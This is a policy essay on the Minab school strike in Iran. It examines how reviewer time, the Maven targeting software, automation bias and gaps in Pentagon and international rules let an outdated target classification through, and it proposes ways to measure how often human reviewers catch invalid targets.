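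The number of people who did this work is not public. For example, 20 people working 12 hours a day for three days would have a total of 720 hours. For 1,000 targets, that is 43 minutes of one person's time per target, to cover every stage from intelligence to final approval. If analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders shared that time equally, each group would have less than nine minutes per target. A hundred people would have 3 hours 36 minutes per target, still less than one analyst might need to trace the history of a doubtful building.

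Software can relieve this pressure if the force uses the time it saves for review. Suppose preparing a target by hand takes 30 of the 43 minutes and software cuts this to three.

| | Minutes per target | Spent on preparation | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, prepared by hand | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| 1,000 targets, prepared with software | 43 | 3 | 40 |
| 3,000 targets, prepared with software | 14 | 3 | 11 |

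Reviewers have three times as long for each target if the list stays the same length. But if commanders triple the list because preparation is faster, reviewers have less time than they did before the software.

The calculation leaves out work done before the crisis. Analysts may have built up a folder on a deliberate target over years, so three days of review need not start from nothing. In Minab, however, the earlier work contained the error. A short final review is most dangerous for an old target, because reviewers have little time to find out what has changed and may assume from a thick folder that they don't need to check.

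Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as reacting quickly in an emergency. The United States chose when to start this operation and could have postponed individual targets. A commander would have a strong reason to include a mobile missile launcher in the first wave, because it could move or fire back before the second. That reason is weak for a two-storey building that had stood in the same place for a decade.

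### What Maven did and what its users expected

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other possible targets. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used Maven in the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for analysts but did not directly create targets.

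According to the officials, people had labelled the school a base years earlier, and this evidence does not show that image software made that mistake. Maven may still have made the error more dangerous by ranking the site highly and presenting it alongside hundreds of sound targets. The label could also have looked better supported than it was if users assumed that Maven had checked its more than 150 data inputs against one another.

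Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they did. If the officials are right, this is automation bias, although Maven may not have had a function for flagging such problems.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can therefore both be true, since users may not know that they are the ones who have to check the data.

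Cohen, citing CNN's sources in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

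If this is correct, at least one system did warn that the intelligence was old. The claim is compatible with over-reliance on Maven only if different people or different screens were involved. Staff might have relied on Maven to flag problems while their superiors dismissed an alert elsewhere. But a warning can also be easy to dismiss when it appears on many targets. If 300 of the 1,000 targets had carried one, and each had taken four hours to recheck, the rechecks would have required 1,200 hours of work, while the 20 people in the illustration had only 720 hours in total. Commanders would have had to find more staff, postpone some targets or ignore some of the warnings.

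### Several reviews and one wrong premise

After Maven, the site went through the usual human reviews. According to the Slovenian summary, staff asked before the final decision whether the target was lawful, whether there was enough intelligence and whether they had taken reasonable measures to reduce the danger to civilians, and they answered yes to all three. Investigators later examined databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs, and found that confidence in the site's military status had been high throughout.

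Anyone who believed the database entry could have given those answers in good faith. As in the earlier arithmetic, more signatures cannot correct a false record that all the reviewers share. A reviewer told to ask how the building was currently used would have had a better chance of catching the error than one asked to confirm that an IRGC facility was a lawful target.

Vetting should have raised that question. Current doctrine still calls it an "optional process", though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command reportedly vetted targets before the attack on Iran. If the Minab site was among them, the agencies either failed to find the newer evidence or did not recognise what it meant.

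Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed Minab. Officials blamed this partly on staff cuts and partly on a separate decision to leave the team out of the planning. The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff after the Kabul strike of 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams, cutting several by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

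Restoring the posts alone would therefore not have been enough. In three 12-hour days, one person has about two minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and a team of ten has about 22. Even ten people could not have studied every target, so they would have had to choose, perhaps starting with old entries in populated areas. That rule might have selected Minab for review, but the reviewers might still have missed the error.

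### Were humans or AI to blame?

In March 2026 Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans rather than AI. They believed analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and had overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain the lists. An internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

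This view is well supported on where the error began, since the old classification and the 2019 remark both point to people and record-keeping. It is less convincing on what followed. Albergotti wrote months before officials described over-reliance on Maven, and the argument that AI could have found the school assumes that someone had set it to look. The AI that Central Command used processed the entry, and no one is known to have received a warning from it that the building was a school.

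Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that users risk "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs". Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in humanitarian law, argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that "human error" should not be treated as a separate explanation when software has shaped what the humans see. She argues that the duty to verify a target also covers the reliability of the system that processes the intelligence, and that a commander cannot meet this duty merely by having a person make the final decision.

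Gbele concedes that people also misidentify targets without software, and she wrote before it was clear how Central Command had used Maven. Her argument does not depend on the software having caused the error. If officers rely on a platform to detect stale data, they have to find out whether it can. Here they could have entered a few sites known to have changed use and checked whether an alert appeared.

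### The re-review function

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven, which already proposed targets, to re-examine the intelligence behind them. According to a person familiar with the matter, the function checks for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

The same person said that the function had already caught some anomalies. Without the number it missed, or the number of false alarms, this shows only that it sometimes works. Its value also depends on which sources it can search. If it rereads only the official database, it may find that every field is consistent with the school being an IRGC facility. It would have needed the 2019 remark, a recent image or public information to find the contradiction. In June the Pentagon introduced a separate, similar AI project, after targeting experts had suggested automatic checks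 against public sites such as Google Maps.

Such a check could save enough time to be practical even in a rushed campaign. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian since analysts last described them. The software flags four of the five, along with 50 real military sites by mistake. A two-hour human review of each of the 54 takes 108 hours, or 15 per cent of the 720 available in the earlier illustration. The fifth civilian site stays on the target list. Reviewers need authority to hold back a flagged target, since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had.

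### The UN finding and the unreleased Pentagon report

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that US forces had not taken every feasible step, as the law requires, to check whether the building was a military target. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, not just negligently.

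The failure to verify is the easier finding to support. Journalists established from public sources that the building was a school, so a military with its own satellites and several days could have done the same. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued similarly in March that the strike could not be called a "blameless mistake" and broke the laws of war even if nobody had deliberately targeted children.

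Recklessness depends on what particular people knew, and the press accounts support different conclusions. Reviewers who were highly confident that the site was a base may have been careless without being aware of a serious risk. Commanders who had read a warning that the intelligence was years old, and approved the strike to save time, would be closer to recklessness. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. US officials do not mention this in their accounts and trace the strike to the old classification. Planners might have had both reasons, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

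The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the country "does not target civilians", and President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. He accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces could have been the cause.

The Pentagon's own report could resolve some of these questions, but it was still unpublished in late November 2026, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic. An Air Force general from outside Central Command had submitted the findings to the command in April. Cohen's sources said leaders had also held off ordering the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay since April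 was due to failures going back years that needed further examination.

In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still under way, and the 30 days would not begin while it maintains this.

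## What current rules require of human review, and how a procedure can be tested

People reviewed and approved the target in Minab, so a rule that only required human approval would not have stopped the strike. Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires human judgment, which sounds stronger. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Under the directive, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must make sure the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

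The directive does not define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text a missed opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association also pointed out the omission. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because a ship's crew facing a missile has seconds and a targeting staff may have weeks. A ten-minute minimum would be impossible for the crew and far too short for the staff. But without any minimum, it is hard to show that a particular review fell short.

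The directive also requires the armed services to test these weapons in realistic conditions and certify that operators are trained. The screen must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by incoming weapons are exempt from these approvals. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

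The 2023 version may not last much longer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The update was due in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by late November.

### Software that only recommends targets

The directive covers only weapon systems. The Maven Smart System displays and ranks possible targets but does not carry a warhead or guide a missile, so the Pentagon could treat it as outside the policy. If it counted as part of a weapon system, it would probably be semi-autonomous. That category includes weapons that find targets, point them out to operators or rank them by priority, as long as an operator decides which to engage.

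| How the Pentagon classifies the software | Do the directive's design, testing and training rules apply? | Do senior officials have to review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not part of a weapon system | No | No |
| Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Part of an autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |

The difference between the first two rows could have mattered in Minab. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information. A screen that met the directive's standard would have had to make clear whether the software checked the age of the data or staff had to check it themselves.

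Even in the second row, the operator's part can be small. The operator must select individual targets or a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, and cannot approve every tank of a certain model. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time or amount of evidence for each selection. Read literally, it would allow an operator to select 1,000 listed buildings with a single click.

The directive also fits Minab poorly because the failures it aims to prevent are "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The commanders in Minab apparently intended to hit the building but believed it was a naval facility. The strike would pass a test that only measured whether weapons hit what operators had selected.

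Recommendation software falls under the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring but come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than a directive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten cannot show how common these gaps are. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

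US targeting doctrine addresses over-reliance more directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, describes the unpublished version that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. But it also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. A strike could then go ahead because nobody objected in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

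### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The broadest international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding and sets no test of whether the training makes reviewers more accurate or only more suspicious.

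The UN talks, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have a narrower subject. They concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. During the talks, the United States and several allies proposed measures to reduce automation bias among operators, but only for autonomous weapons. An analyst who approves names on a list knows who the target is meant to be, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover that analyst's work.

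The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

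Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Existing humanitarian law still applies to all these weapons.

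### Legislation after Minab

No US law passed since the strike appears to set a standard for human review of targets that software recommends. The most direct response in Congress is the House provision, described earlier, that would give the Armed Services Committee the Pentagon's report on Minab.

The Senate has concentrated on AI and autonomous weapons more generally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved rules on both in mid-2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. In October it was still unclear whether the final law would include that command, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

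Legislative text recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defense secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of Directive 3000.09, including the reason and expected duration. The definition of a weapon system would limit this oversight, because software that only recommends targets needs no senior review. There would be no review to waive, so Congress would receive no notice.

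### Is a human approver enough?

The best argument that a human approver is a sufficient legal safeguard is that the people who plan and decide on attacks must already do everything feasible to verify targets. A commander who signs a folder unread, despite having time to read it, fails that duty whether or not software was involved, so a special rule for AI may add nothing. A named person can also consider facts that the software lacks, refuse the strike, and answer in court for the decision.

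Detailed rules could also do harm. A mandatory 30-minute review might keep a conscientious officer from stopping a rocket launcher that was about to fire, and a careless officer could let the time pass without reading anything.

Critics can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because a court can judge compliance with the duty to verify only after a strike, if it ever sees the evidence, while the people in the building need someone to notice the mistake beforehand. An approver who relies in good faith on a false record may miss the error without being careless enough to be guilty of a crime. Automation bias can also lead an approver to accept the software's mistakes. Gbele and Wolf therefore extend the duty to verify to the software and procedure that shape the approver's decision.

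A related contract dispute shows how little a requirement for human decisions can rule out. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued that the technology was not reliable enough, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon also says that people make these decisions. By all accounts people made the decision in Minab, so that strike would have been consistent with both positions.

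The case for relying on an approver is persuasive about who should bear responsibility. Whether approvers prevent mistakes depends on how often they catch them. There appear to be no published figures on this for any targeting staff, but a force could collect them.

### How airports test their screeners

Airport security has a system called threat image projection that measures this kind of performance during ordinary work. It inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message explains that it was a test, and if they don't respond within a set time, a message tells them they missed it. Supervisors can then count how many of the projected weapons each screener finds.

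Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, examined whether such records measure individuals fairly. They concluded that supervisors need to pool many results and use a large library of images representative of the items screeners have to find. Results also depend on how hard each image is, for example because of the angle of the weapon, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is, so a screener who misses two of ten weapons may just have been shown two hard images.

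Some evidence suggests that practice with frequent threats and feedback helps. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US officers on simulated bags. The officers showed the same prevalence effect, finding a larger share of the weapons when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. After the block with frequent weapons and feedback, they also did better on a new block with rare weapons than they had at the start. The experiment cannot show how long the improvement lasts, and general practice may explain part of it.

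### Planting false targets in an exercise

A targeting staff could run a similar test in five steps:

1. People outside the staff write folders for invalid targets, using errors from past investigations. One might describe a clinic as a headquarters, and another might use an image from before a school opened.
2. They mix these with a larger number of folders for valid targets.
3. Reviewers examine all the folders with their normal software and the time they would have in an operation.
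4. The testers count the invalid targets that reviewers catch and the valid ones that they wrongly reject.
5. The testers show reviewers what they missed, and why.

The test needs valid folders because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose there are 450 valid folders and 50 invalid ones. Catching 45 of the invalid ones is a good result if reviewers also reject only 10 valid ones, but much less useful if they reject 200.

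A false folder with the coordinates of a real clinic could get the clinic bombed if it reached a live target list, whereas a missed test image at an airport harms nobody. An exercise should therefore use a separate network or invented places, and the software should prevent any exercise record from becoming a strike order.

Making the folders convincing also takes work, because each reviewing agency uses its own intelligence. The testers need to invent matching images, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Otherwise an agency may reject the target merely because it finds no intelligence about it. The testers can also hide the decisive evidence where it might be in a real case. To imitate Minab, they could put an analyst's remark about a school in a tool that is not connected to the main database and see whether anyone finds it.

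Testers can use the same folders to check whether software helps. They would randomly assign reviewers and folders to groups, one working with the software and another without it. A third group could use the software with its warnings about old data switched off. If that group approved more outdated targets than the group without software, this would be evidence of automation bias.

### What 45 catches out of 50 would show

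If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted invalid targets, the observed catch rate is 90 per cent. Chance affects such a small test, so the result needs a confidence interval. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 50 and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence, which gives an interval of 79 to 96 per cent. The reviewers' true miss rate on targets like these could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent, so they might let through from about 40 to more than 200 of every 1,000 invalid targets.

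| Planted targets | Caught | 95 per cent interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

Comparing two procedures takes a large sample. If one group catches 45 of 50 planted targets and another catches 40 of 50, the difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 90 and 80 per cent, testers would need about 200 planted targets for each procedure.

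The formula also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If five reviewers each examine the same ten invalid folders, their 50 verdicts cover only ten different problems, and one very difficult folder could account for all five misses. If the reviewers always agreed with each other, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the interval would widen to 60–98 per cent.

A larger exercise would narrow the interval, but the planted errors might still be easier to catch than those in a real war. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted targets have obvious faults, such as mistyped coordinates, and ten are based on false records that look sound. Reviewers catch all 40 obvious faults and five of the ten false records, which gives the 90 per cent. If a war produced ten obvious faults and 40 false records, the same reviewers, catching each kind at the same rate, would catch 30 out of 50, or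 60 per cent.

Reviewers also know they are being tested. They may look harder for traps, and no commander is waiting for their answer while troops are under fire. In the test, one folder in ten was invalid, but in an operation it might be one in 200, and reviewers may then become less watchful, as the airport officers did. An enemy can also invent deceptions that the testers did not think of. The 90 per cent figure would therefore be more useful for comparing procedures, or for finding which errors a staff tends to miss, than for predicting civilian deaths. If reviewers cannot find false records even when they expect a test, they are unlikely to do better in an operation.

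### Measuring review during an operation

A force can also gather evidence from real targets through a blind second review, in which another team examines the same proposals without seeing the first team's verdicts. Suppose both teams review 1,000 proposed targets. The first finds 12 invalid targets and the second finds 10, and six targets are on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's 12. If it finds about half of all invalid targets, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so both missed about four.

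Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the teams' errors are independent. If both teams overlook the same difficult cases, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The calculation also can't account for a false record that both teams trust, so the second team should have its own sources.

Logs of rejected targets would allow another estimate of how many invalid targets reviewers approve. The rejection rate alone is not enough, because reviewers who reject 2 per cent of proposals may be careless, or the software may be making few mistakes. Suppose that in one month they correctly reject 18 invalid targets. If they catch 90 per cent, as in the exercise, there were about 20 invalid targets and they approved two. The full interval of 79 to 96 per cent gives a range of about one to five approved. The number would be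 higher if the exercise was easier than the real work.

The log should record the reason for every decision, including approvals. If only rejections required an explanation, rejecting a target would be more work than approving it, and a reviewer with twenty folders left would be tempted to approve the doubtful ones. A September 2026 Pentagon memo sets a similar rule for access to counter-drone equipment, though not for decisions to strike. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any official who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

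Checks on the age of the data need to use the date when someone last observed the building's function, not the date of the database entry. Once an observation passes the age limit, the software could block approval until someone rechecks the building's function or a named commander overrides the block and gives a reason. Auditors could then count the overrides. If commanders override 280 of 300 blocks, either the limit is too strict or they are ignoring it. Rechecking a random sample of the 280 would show which.

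To find out how AI affects civilian harm, researchers also need to know which strikes used it and how. Software might have proposed the target, ranked it, suggested a weapon or only searched for nearby schools. A useful record would note each of these uses and the rules in force on the day of the strike. Researchers could then compare strikes that used AI with those that did not, a comparison that secrecy around Maven prevented in Somalia. The results could still mislead if commanders used the software mainly for the hardest targets.

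### Secrecy, cost and delay

An enemy could use a published list of the errors reviewers miss to make a barracks look like a clinic, or to provoke a strike on a real clinic. Disclosing which individual strikes used AI could reveal where the software works. These are good reasons to keep folders and individual results secret, but they apply less to an overall catch rate or a yearly count of AI-assisted strikes. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the rest. The GAO's published survey shows that an outside auditor can report on military AI without releasing everything it has seen.

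Commanders may worry that test results could be used against them in court. If a force measures a miss rate of 20 per cent and changes nothing, a prosecutor could use the result as evidence that the force knew of the risk. But a force that avoids testing for this reason will find it harder to argue that it did everything feasible to verify its targets.

The staff time needed depends on the size of the test. If writing a convincing invalid folder takes two days, 50 of them take 100 working days. Reviewing 500 folders for two hours each takes another 1,000 hours, and the Pentagon has been cutting the civilian-harm staff who might do some of this work. Starting with old files from past investigations would take less time, although experienced reviewers might recognise them. NSPM-11 already requires standard methods for testing AI systems in national security, and the Pentagon could extend them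 to the people who review the systems' output.

Unlike peacetime exercises, blind review during a war can delay strikes, but a force could review only a sample of targets. Reviewing a random 100 of 1,000 targets for two hours each would take 200 hours, and might add little delay if the second team worked at the same time as the first. For urgent targets, the second team could do its review after the strike, using only the information available before it. That would be too late to prevent a mistaken strike, but the force could still learn how often its reviewers were wrong.
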